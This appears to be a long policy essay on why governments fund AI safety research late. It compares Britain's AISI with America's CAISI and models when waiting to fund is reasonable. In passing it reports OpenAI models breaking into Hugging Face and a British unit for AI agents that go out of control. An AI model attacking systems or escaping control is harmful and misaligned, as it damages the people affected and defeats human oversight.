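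Suppose governments increase safety funding 100 times, and 30 of those increases follow a crisis. If people remember 90 percent of those 30 but only 10 percent of the other 70, they will remember 27 increases that followed a crisis and seven that did not. Crises would then seem to explain 79 percent of the increases, although they preceded only 30 percent.

People also forget crises that led to no money. To measure the effect of a crisis, a researcher would need to compare how often funding rises after one with how often it rises anyway. If budgets go up within a year of 60 percent of crises but also go up in 50 percent of ordinary years, a crisis makes an increase only 10 percentage points more likely. The July attack counts twice, once for Britain, where funding rose, and once for the United States, where it has not so far.

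Funding that was already being arranged can also look like a reaction to a crisis. For example, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution came in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face attack, but the two had been talking for six weeks by then, so they must have started before the attack.

Crises still matter. In 1938, 1962 and 2014 Congress acted within months after years of inaction, and it probably would not have done so then without the deaths. The bias mainly affects people's estimates of how often crises lead to action. It also makes early funding seem more unusual than it is, which could discourage officials from asking for it.

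### How long the money lasts

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress greatly expanded grants to help states prepare for health emergencies. The main grant then fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of 28 percent, or about half after inflation. In those years, bird flu, swine flu, Ebola and Zika each brought temporary extra money but did not stop the regular budget from shrinking. Counter-terrorism has followed a similar path. In a *Guardian* report from September 2026, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, experts warn that budget cuts and the loss of knowledgeable officials have raised the risk of another attack.

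Other responses have lasted longer. A 1938 law still requires American companies to prove that a new drug is safe, and the computer emergency team has outlived the network it was set up to protect. The drug law survives because Congress would have to vote to end it, while a preparedness grant shrinks unless Congress votes to maintain it. The emergency team had no such protection, but it had work every day, so its value was obvious even in years without a famous attack. A vaccine stockpile, by contrast, can sit unused for a decade, and an official looking for savings may see only the cost of storing it.

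By this standard AISI is fairly well placed, since companies keep releasing models for it to test, but the £120 million may turn out to be a single payment. If AISI spends £40 million of it a year for three years on top of its regular budget and ministers don't renew the money, its annual budget will fall from £106 million to £66 million, a 38 percent cut. It could reduce the damage by using the extra money for equipment and fixed-term research, but then it couldn't offer permanent jobs to the specialists it most needs.

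Even a permanent increase could lose its value quickly. The preparedness grants took 18 years to lose half their purchasing power, but a flat AISI budget would do so in less than four if testing costs rose by 20 percent a year.

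## Why governments tend to pay late

Britain and the United States saw the same AI incidents in 2026, but only Britain responded with much new money for its safety institute. Political scientists have several explanations for why governments pay late or not at all, mostly from studies of hurricanes, oil spills and ordinary budgets. The proposed causes include voters, overloaded governments, officials who doubt the danger, and companies that dislike outside tests. These explanations predict different outcomes, so comparing the two countries helps show which ones fit.

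### What voters reward

A government that builds a flood wall spends money now, and if the wall works, voters see nothing happen. After a flood, the same government can send money to people who will remember it on election day. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to neglect the wall and pay for relief instead.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For about 3,100 counties, it compared the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending over the previous three years. The method compares each county with itself at other elections, so a county that always votes Republican or floods every spring doesn't distort the result. It also removes the effect of nationwide changes in each election year.

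Disaster relief won votes, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

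Preparedness was probably the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one cycle. Flood defences last longer than that. If they wear out by 6 percent a year and later savings are discounted by 4 percent a year, the total saving is about $15 per dollar.

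The statistical margin of error alone puts that figure anywhere from about $3 to $27. The next dollar would also save less than the average one if officials fund the most urgent projects first. The figure doesn't apply to AI safety research, because nobody has twenty years of damage records for it.

Healy and Malhotra also looked into why voters behave this way. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion over who deserved the credit was probably not the cause. They ignored large projects as much as small ones. Relief payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, won votes, but relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that kind of preparedness spending.

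By this logic, after an AI disaster the government would compensate victims before it funded research, because a safety institute doesn't pay voters before or after an attack. But CAISI's budget is too small for votes to explain a president's choices about it. Spending the centre's requested $17 million increase on disaster relief instead would win about 630 votes nationwide, and fewer after adjusting for inflation.

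Members of Congress may have more to gain from spending the money elsewhere, though this is only a guess about their motives. NIST's 2026 budget contained $663 million for projects that members had chosen, 66 times CAISI's share, and a new laboratory back home is easier to show to voters than a test report. Healy and Malhotra looked at Senate elections, but their results were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

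Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about COVID-19, again found that most respondents preferred prevention.

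People may sound more public-spirited in a survey than they are in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. From 1990 to 2022, American voters passed nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to them, or 82 percent. Over a similar period, they passed 75 percent of all referendums from legislatures. With only 11 cases, the gap is less than one referendum. Voters seem to support disaster preparedness about as much as the other measures legislatures put to them.

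Both studies can be right, because survey respondents learn what the governor spent, whereas most voters in a real election have never heard of the flood wall. Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention gets too little publicity, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If publicity is the problem, politicians could win votes by making prevention visible. Airport security after September 2001 fits this explanation, since every passenger sees it and the government spent heavily on it. Few voters will see an AI safety institute at work, although a series of alarming incidents might make them ask whether one exists.

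### A crowded agenda

Governments may also pay late because officials have too many problems to think about. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems competing for attention, the proposed solutions, and politics, including who holds power and what officials think the public wants (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). When the three meet, supporters of a change have what Kingdon called a window of opportunity to push it through.

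These windows close quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so someone has to prepare one in advance. Attention faded even in New Orleans, which flooded during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress granted $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control after the storm. In late 2006, 30 percent of the city's residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to Healy and Malhotra. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of its voters ranked them first. The two polls asked slightly different questions, which may account for some of the drop.

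Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate. His definition, which DeLeo and colleagues use, requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare. It must also cause harm or show that harm is possible, the harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time.

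The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition fairly well, but it harmed only one company and killed nobody. DeLeo and colleagues explain that severe or widespread events are more likely to change policy, and that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change. Experience with a problem usually has to build up first. The incidents from July to October 2026 came closer to such a buildup than the attack alone did.

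Even intense attention may not change policy. School shootings in the United States make news but rarely change the law, because opposing groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to a new law on oil pollution the next year.

Much of the danger from AI builds up gradually, like an epidemic, and shows up in test results that get more worrying with each new model. DeLeo and colleagues argue that worsening figures, like sudden disasters, can put a problem on the agenda if they worsen fast enough, as they did with Ebola in 2014. The hacking abilities of the models released in spring 2026 may have had this effect on American officials, who were restricting models by June.

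Attention alone doesn't explain why an issue can stay quiet for years. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the argument of political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that a "policy monopoly" can prevent change for a long time. A policy monopoly is a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who decides on it. American AI policy may have had something like this in 2025, when President Trump put two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of it. Both left those posts in 2026. The Associated Press reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the Super Intelligence Force. The issue has passed from investors to security officials, but CAISI's budget is still $10 million.

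### Long calms and sudden jumps

If governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, most budgets should hardly change from year to year and a few should change enormously. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found this pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. In most of them, increases came in more sudden jumps than cuts did.

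One measure of the pattern is kurtosis, which is high when a set of changes contains many small ones and a few extreme ones:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)^4 ÷ [average of (change − mean change)^2]^2

The fourth power gives extreme changes a very large weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose one agency's budget grows by 10 percent every other year, another's grows by 50 percent once every ten years, and both stay flat in the other years. The yearly changes average 5 percent for both, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first agency and about 8 for the second.

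Jones and colleagues described the changes with a power function, in which large changes are rarer than small ones but much more common than on a bell curve. With an exponent of 2, for instance, changes of at least 40 percent are a quarter as common as changes of at least 20 percent. Fatke, Breunig and Jones later warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020) that the graphs researchers use to detect power functions can be misleading. Their warning applies more to the exact formula than to the jumps, because kurtosis doesn't depend on the formula.

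Baumgartner et al. (2009) also compared institutions within each country and found higher kurtosis where reaching a decision takes more effort. To see why, suppose a testing centre's need grows by $5 million a year. A minister who can move money with a signature may raise its budget every year. A legislature that needs its committees, two chambers and a president to agree may not act until the gap reaches $20 million. The centre then gets no increase for three years and $20 million in the fourth. Both centres end up with the same annual budget, but the second is short by an average of $7.5 million a year over the four years, even though nobody opposed the spending.

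CAISI's three years at $10 million, followed by a request for $27 million, look much like this pattern. But so do the early budgets of many small agencies, and AISI's funding was also uneven. Neither institute has had enough budgets to calculate a meaningful kurtosis.

### Doubt, growth and China

A government that doubts the warnings will wait for an accident to change its mind. Britain's ministers express no such doubts. On 12 October 2026, two weeks before the Budget, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that the country must prepare now for serious future incidents, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The American position is less settled. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but he has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers, which suggests he is unsure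 whether the warnings are right.

Officials may also accept the risk but care more about economic growth. British governments have wanted growth too, but have used it as a reason to pay for safety. In February 2025 Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) announced AISI's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and promised to raise public confidence so that more people would use AI. Less than three weeks later, DSIT gave the same reason for a £5 million research fund in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In October 2026 HM Treasury argued that security spending gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

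A wish for growth can therefore lead officials to fund safety research if they expect safety to attract customers, or to hold back if they expect tests to drive companies away. But what officials say about growth is weak evidence of their motives. A minister who mainly worries about biological weapons might still talk about growth if that made the money easier to get.

If officials think that the country with the strongest AI will dominate the others, they will see anything that might slow the companies as dangerous. President Trump has said that the Super Intelligence Force would keep the United States dominant in AI. Fear of falling behind China could explain a reluctance to regulate, but it explains CAISI's small budget poorly. The centre's tests are voluntary, so a larger staff would hardly slow anyone. CAISI also tests Chinese models, which is a reason to expand it.

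In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A government that feared delay above everything else would not have done so, which also counts against a simple version of this argument.

### What the companies ask for

AI companies' public requests don't fit the crudest account of lobbying, in which they persuade politicians to underfund the bodies that examine them. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. In Britain the technology industry's trade body, techUK, had asked the government for more AISI funding before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the £120 million a "welcome win". ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) quotes an executive at the software company Veeam who found the investment "hugely encouraging".

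Companies have good reasons to want a well-funded tester. Taxpayers pay for it, its staff may find faults that the company missed, and customers may trust a model more if a government has examined it. A voluntary tester also bothers companies less than a regulator that can fine them. A company can therefore ask for a bigger CAISI and oppose compulsory tests without contradicting itself. A public request takes little effort, and doesn't show how hard OpenAI pressed the point in private.

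If lobbying matters here, it probably affects the institutes' powers more than their budgets. Neither AISI nor CAISI can force a company to hand over an unreleased model, although one has several times the other's budget. But ministers who wanted growth might have kept the tests voluntary without any lobbying. Any account of lobbying's influence on either institute is a guess until a researcher finds out what officials had planned before the companies spoke to them.

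### Britain and the United States compared

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how well the prediction fits the two countries.

| Explanation | Prediction | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reward only relief | Little money for safety research anywhere | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Limited attention | More money soon after alarming events | Fits some of the October 2026 money | Doesn't fit so far |
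| Costly decisions | Quicker money where fewer people have to agree | Fits | Fits |
| Doubt about the risk | Money follows the beliefs of those in power | Fits | Fits poorly for presidents; unclear for Congress |
| Priority for growth | Less money where growth comes first | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
| Rivalry with China | Less money where the race matters most | Fits | Fits the amount, but not the June restrictions |
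| Industry resistance | Less money where companies object | Companies asked for more and AISI got it | OpenAI asked for more and CAISI didn't get it |

The best-supported explanation for late funding is the difficulty of reaching a decision. Rishi Sunak's ministers could announce £100 million and start hiring, whereas CAISI has to wait for Congress, and a stopgap budget now holds its funding at the old rate. That funding was the same under President Biden as under President Trump, although their administrations disagreed about CAISI's mission. If the president's beliefs had determined the amount, it should have changed.

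But procedure can't be the whole explanation. In January 2026 Congress did pass a full spending law, and it limited CAISI to $10 million. Once Congress had agreed on a bill, a larger figure for CAISI would have been a tiny change, but nobody with enough influence seems to have wanted one badly enough. The explanations overlap, because the harder a decision is, the more its supporters have to care about it. Doubt, a preference for growth or lack of interest could each have left CAISI without strong enough support, and the budget figures can't show which did.

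Lack of attention is a weaker explanation for what happened later in the year, because members of Congress discussed the Hugging Face attack at once and Representative Obernolte already had a bill to authorise more money for CAISI. A follower of Kingdon could say that the politics were not right. That may be true, but it could be said of every failure unless the theory includes a way to recognise the right politics beforehand.

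Britain offers the clearest sign that the incidents brought new money. The Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Ministers probably would not have created such a unit without the events of that summer. The £40 million is about 6 percent of the at least £700 million that techUK counts in the final AI package.

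Voters don't explain the difference between the two countries, because safety research pays individual voters nothing in either one. They may still help explain why both governments spend so much less on it than researchers say is needed.

Another possible reason for the contrast is that Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect and can gain influence by testing other countries' models. This may have helped, but Australia and Canada are in much the same position and spend far less. Free riding on other countries' research might explain their small budgets, but it would be a less plausible reason for the United States to spend little, since most of the leading models come from there.

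Comparing Britain and the United States cannot settle which of the seven explanations are right, because they are only two countries and they differ in many other ways. The new Congress will provide a better test. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers, so different people will set the priorities, but the procedure will stay the same and President Trump will still have to sign the bills. If CAISI's budget rises well above the $27 million the administration requested, the old majority's priorities were probably a large part of the problem. If it stays near $10 million despite support in both parties, the procedure will look more important.

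## When waiting is reasonable

A government may have good reason to hold back money for AI safety research. It may expect to know more in a year, and it can still spend the money on whatever turns out to matter most. Economists have studied this kind of delay since the 1970s, at first mostly in decisions about forests and roads.

### Early money and the wrong problem

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best case for delay in his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. People see distant dangers poorly, so a researcher may spend ten years on one way of making AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

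But Ord still wanted funders to act in the meantime. He thought early work on choosing a direction or bringing people into the field could be worth ten times as much as the same work later. He also wanted some early research to find out whether the danger was real. Some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring twice as many people at the end may not make up for a late start, though he was least sure of this point.

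His argument for waiting depended on having plenty of time. Based on surveys of experts, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. In a different series of surveys, AI researchers in 2016 gave 2061 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. By December 2024 their answer was 2042, 18 years ahead, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). People designing tests for AI agents today don't have to guess what agents will look like, but the argument still has some force for research on systems that nobody has built.

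Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when delaying safety research is worthwhile. In his scenario, an AI company needs 18 months to get from a model that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. The chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75 percent, a judgement he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company can stop improving its models for a year and move the freed compute to safety research. If it does this at the start, the risk falls to 15 percent, and no later date gives a lower risk.

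Gan then assumes that better models triple the productivity of safety research, and the best date to begin a pause is still the start. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best date is only two months later. Waiting helps noticeably only when both happen. The best date is then about nine months in, and the risk falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Under his original assumptions, a pause that begins in roughly the last month makes things worse, because the company already has a dangerous model and little development left to protect.

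These results are about when a company should do safety research, which is similar to, but not the same as, a government's decision about when to pay for it. They also depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody has measured. But they show that "we will know more later" isn't enough to justify delay, even when it is true.

### The value of keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind risk.

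OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Next year she will learn whether the forest is valuable. Keeping it is worth 320 in total if it is valuable and 60 if it isn't, while clearing it next year is worth 140 in either case. With even odds, committing now to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting a year and then choosing is worth 230 on average, because she can still clear the forest if it turns out to be worth little. Waiting also beats clearing the forest at once.

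Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting and learning, compared with making the best decision possible today. It exists only if there is something to learn. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule that investors should commit money they can't get back only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

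Applied to AI, the argument supports caution both about spending money and about risking irreversible harm. Money spent on a test that soon becomes obsolete is lost, but a company also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and nobody can reverse deaths from a biological weapon. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change, where governments that wait avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming. A wasted research grant is usually a much smaller loss than a disaster, so option value is a better reason to delay a dangerous release than to delay paying for research.

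Research also makes waiting worthwhile. The owner of the forest gains from waiting only because she will learn what is in it, and somebody may have to pay for the survey. Governments learn some things about AI without paying, from companies' own tests and from accidents, but they are unlikely to learn much that way about faults that companies have a reason to keep quiet about.

### A simple model of the choice

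Suppose preparing for some danger from AI costs *C*, and the danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, there is a probability *q* that a warning comes early enough to prepare. If the danger is real but no such warning comes, a government that waited suffers extra harm *D* and then pays for the preparations anyway.

| What happens | Cost if the government prepares now | Cost if it waits |
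|---|---|---|
| The danger isn't real | C | 0 |
| The danger is real and a warning comes in time | C | C |
| The danger is real and no warning comes in time | C | C + D |

Preparing now always costs *C*. Waiting costs *pC* + *p*(1 − *q*)*D* on average, so preparing now is cheaper when:

C(1 − p) < p(1 − q)D

The left side is the average amount wasted on a danger that isn't real, and the right side is the average harm that early preparation avoids.

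With *C* = £100 million, *p* = 0.1 and *D* = £10 billion, the left side is £90 million. If *q* is 0.5, the right side is £500 million, so the government should prepare. If *q* is 0.95, the right side is £50 million, so the government should wait. The two sides are equal at *q* = 0.91. These figures are illustrative, and other values of *p* and *D* change this threshold considerably. With a preparation cost of £100 million, the government should prepare now if *q* is below the number in the table.

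| Probability that the danger is real | Harm of £10 billion | Harm of £100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.999 |

For a harm of £10 billion, the case for waiting depends heavily on whether the probability is 1 percent or 10 percent. At 1 percent, waiting is nearly always cheaper. For a harm of £100 billion, a government would have to be very confident in its warnings to justify waiting at any of these probabilities.

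The model leaves out Ord's worry that early money may go to the wrong problem. If that happens, the government has wasted £100 million and is no better prepared. Waiting costs £510 million on average when *q* is 0.5, so preparing now is cheaper unless the chance of choosing the wrong problem is above 80 percent. If Ord is right that early research is worth less than a tenth of later research, waiting is better. An 80 percent chance of choosing the wrong problem seems much too high for tests of existing AI models.

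The model also assumes that preparation works perfectly. In the example, the tipping point falls from 0.91 to 0.82 if preparation prevents only half of the harm, and to 0.10 if it prevents only a tenth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even without counting future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk of extinction with spending that does little to reduce it. One percent of British GDP is about £30 billion, so someone who thinks Jones's figure is 100 times too high could still support spending £300 million a year.

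Preparations may cost more after a warning because the need for testing keeps growing. If the price triples, the average cost of waiting rises by only £20 million, because the government has a one in ten chance of having to pay it. This increase is much smaller than the cost of running out of time.

### How likely the danger is

Published forecasts of harm from AI differ enormously, partly because they are about different events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a very good record of predicting events.

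| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |
| AI experts | The same | 62% |
| General public | The same | 35% |
| AI experts | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, if progress is rapid | 5% |
| AI experts | The same, if progress is slow | 1% |

None of these events matches the £10 billion harm in the example. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so an accident that killed 50 people would count as roughly £370 million of harm. A £10 billion disaster is therefore less likely than the first event in the table but probably much more likely than the last.

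Other groups are more pessimistic. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. Assuming cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent. Forecasts from AI models also varied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave estimates between 1.5 and 7.5 percent for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050.

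*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that forecasts of human extinction don't come from any validated method. That is a fair objection to using them as *p*, but it is specifically about extinction, and one of the essay's two authors advises the institute's expert panel.

Smaller harms are easier to count. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is about £18 billion for one country in one year, well above the £10 billion in the example. Safety research would prevent only part of it, since much of this crime is ordinary fraud. Still, a government can think that *p* is at least 10 percent for a harm of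 that size without believing that AI threatens extinction.

### Whether a warning would come in time

For *q* to be high, somebody has to notice the danger, the government has to act on the warning, and enough time has to remain for the preparations. If these are independent, each has to be about 97 percent likely for *q* to reach 0.91.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to waiting. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without killing anyone, and Britain gave AISI more money three months later. Some of the institute's forecasters expect smaller disasters of this kind to lead to protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. Governments can also restrict a model quickly, as the United States did in June, without waiting for a legislature to grant money.

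But the same attack brought CAISI no extra money, and the flaws in PHP came with almost no notice. Even Britain's original taskforce took 13 months to publish its first test results. A warning six months before a disaster may therefore be real but too late for this model, though it would probably leave enough time to move an existing team to a new problem.

Better warnings don't always favour waiting, either. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) concluded that foundations should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The figure rose to as much as 35 percent if AGI is close and safety is hard. When the analysis included a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives, it was best to spend more in the early years, probably because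 last-minute money achieves more when it can build on earlier research.

In their model, patience is sometimes best. If safety is hard and AGI is far away, the best spending rate is close to 5 percent, because saved money earns a return and can achieve more later. But savings can disappear. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders they mention, collapsed within weeks of their article, along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. Government agencies usually can't save for years, since much of their funding expires if unspent.

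### How fast the field can grow

A small field may also be unable to use a sudden rise in funding. How much it can use depends mostly on how many experienced people can supervise newcomers.

Suppose a team has 20 experienced testers, training one newcomer takes a quarter of a tester's time, and a newcomer does half as much work as an experienced tester in the first year. If the team hires 20 newcomers, its payroll doubles but its output rises by only a quarter, from 20 testers' worth to 25. If it hires 40, its payroll triples and its output rises to 30. Once those 40 have a year's experience, output can reach 60. A minister who judged the expansion by its first year would probably think it had failed.

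The evidence suggests that good projects are easier to find than staff. AISI's Alignment Project had no money for 41 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted, so it could have used more funding immediately. But the EU AI Office has struggled to fill its posts, Canada's research programme spent only 9 percent of its grant in its first year, and NIST, under a hiring freeze, left a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted. Grants to existing teams can therefore grow faster than an agency's headcount. Eventually, though, larger grants would also be limited by the shortage of staff, and funders would bid up the pay of the same few people.

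A field's limited capacity to absorb money is a good reason not to multiply its budget by ten in one year, but a poor reason to keep the budget flat, because people gain experience by doing the work. If a field can grow by 50 percent a year without lowering its standards, a tenfold expansion takes almost six years. A government that waits two years for the field to mature may still need almost six more. However, Ord warned that a movement that grows too quickly can lose its values or collapse, so 50 percent may be too fast for some organisations.

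### Starting small

Governments can fund AI safety research in stages, paying for a small team first and deciding on the rest when they know more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends a similar approach for companies adopting AI. A company that runs a pilot project learns how the technology works in its own organisation, which it wouldn't learn by waiting, and can still put off the larger decision.

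In the earlier example, suppose the government spends £20 million of the £100 million now and the other £80 million only if the danger proves real. Suppose the first team also watches for trouble, which raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.95. The average cost is then £20 million at the start, £8 million for the second stage and £50 million of harm, or £78 million in total. That is less than the cost of preparing fully now (£100 million) or waiting (£510 million).

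Funding the small team is better than waiting even if the team raises *q* by only two percentage points. To be better than full preparation, the team has to raise *q* to about 0.93, which is much harder. Staged funding is therefore almost always better than waiting, but it is better than full preparation only if the first stage provides very reliable warnings.

The calculation assumes that the government pays for the second stage in time. A small start can become an excuse for never finishing, because ministers can point to the team whenever somebody asks what they are doing about AI. If they ignore half of the team's timely warnings, the average cost rises from £78 million to £553 million, which is more than it would have been if they had never set up the team and had acted on every timely warning they got without it.

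Governments can also keep asking for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that calls for "evidence-based" policy helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It recommends that governments begin with rules that help people find and study AI's risks. By the same logic, a minister who says the evidence is too weak to justify a large budget should be willing to pay for better evidence.

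According to earlier work cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a small first investment keeps an option open only if the investor has a credible right to continue, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision to make later. CAISI's $10 million a year limits the loss, and Congress can raise the budget in any year, but no date or test result obliges it to decide whether to. Representative Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody knew how much the centre needed, and that will still be unknown next year unless somebody has the job of finding out.

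## Funding rules that shorten the delay

Governments can write funding rules in advance so officials don't have to ask for money in the middle of an emergency. They already use such rules for drug reviews, genome research and epidemics. Readers can judge each rule by asking whether the money arrives without a new vote, whether it grows with the need, whether the funded body stays independent, and how the rule has failed before.

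| Design | New vote needed? | Grows with need? | Threat to independence | Past failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year budget | At renewal | Only with built-in increases | Legislators can reopen it | Congress moved biodefence money elsewhere |
| Fixed share | Not separately | With the larger programme | That programme's managers | Genome ethics research had little route into policy |
| Industry fee | Depends on the law | Yes, if based on revenue | Reliance on the payers | A court rejected the EU's method |
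| Reserve fund | Only to refill it | No | Officials choose when to use it | Too small for COVID-19 |
| Automatic trigger | No | Only in emergencies | Whoever confirms the event | Pandemic bonds paid late |

### Budgets for several years

An institute with a multi-year budget doesn't have to argue for its existence every year. The Federation of American Scientists proposes such a budget for an enlarged CAISI, with a separate line in the federal budget. It suggests that Congress authorise the centre for five years and have congressional auditors review the work after three. The money would also need to stay available until spent, or a late spending bill could still delay the work.

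In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments against biological and other attacks, because companies wouldn't develop them without a reliable buyer. It later moved well over $1 billion of this to other health programmes. Some of those programmes may have been worth funding, but companies that had invested because of the promised money could no longer count on it.

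The commitment should also include yearly increases. If the need grows by 20 percent a year, a budget that rises by 10 percent a year covers 71 percent of the need in the fifth year, compared with 48 percent for a flat budget.

### A fixed share of a larger programme

When the US Human Genome Project began in 1990, its leaders set aside 3 percent of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers could refuse people with risky genes. Scholars therefore got money to study these questions years before most patients had a genetic test. The share at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later rose to 5 percent, and Congress wrote that into law in 1993. The project cost roughly $3 billion, and 3 to 5 percent of that is $90 million to $150 million.

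This research did not need a separate vote each year, and its budget rose with spending on the genome. But it depended on the agencies running the project, and the head of its advisory group resigned in 1996 after disputes over the group's independence. The research also had no direct way to change the law. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, although most of that delay was political.

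Three to 5 percent of the $5 billion that American agencies committed to AI-assisted science in July 2026 would be $150 million to $250 million for safety research. Three percent of Isambard-AI's yearly computing capacity is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough for about 70 full training runs like those of Tice and colleagues.

If safety funding is set as a share of the public AI research budget, a government that cut that budget would cut safety research too, even while private companies were spending more on dangerous models. A share therefore suits outside research grants better than an institute's core staff, who need a steady income. Officials could also fill the quota by relabeling ordinary work as safety research.

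### What drug companies pay for

In the early 1990s, patients and drug companies complained that the FDA took too long to review new medicines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency tries to meet target review times. Companies originally paid a fee for each application and annual fees for factories and products, so the agency had income even when few applications came in.

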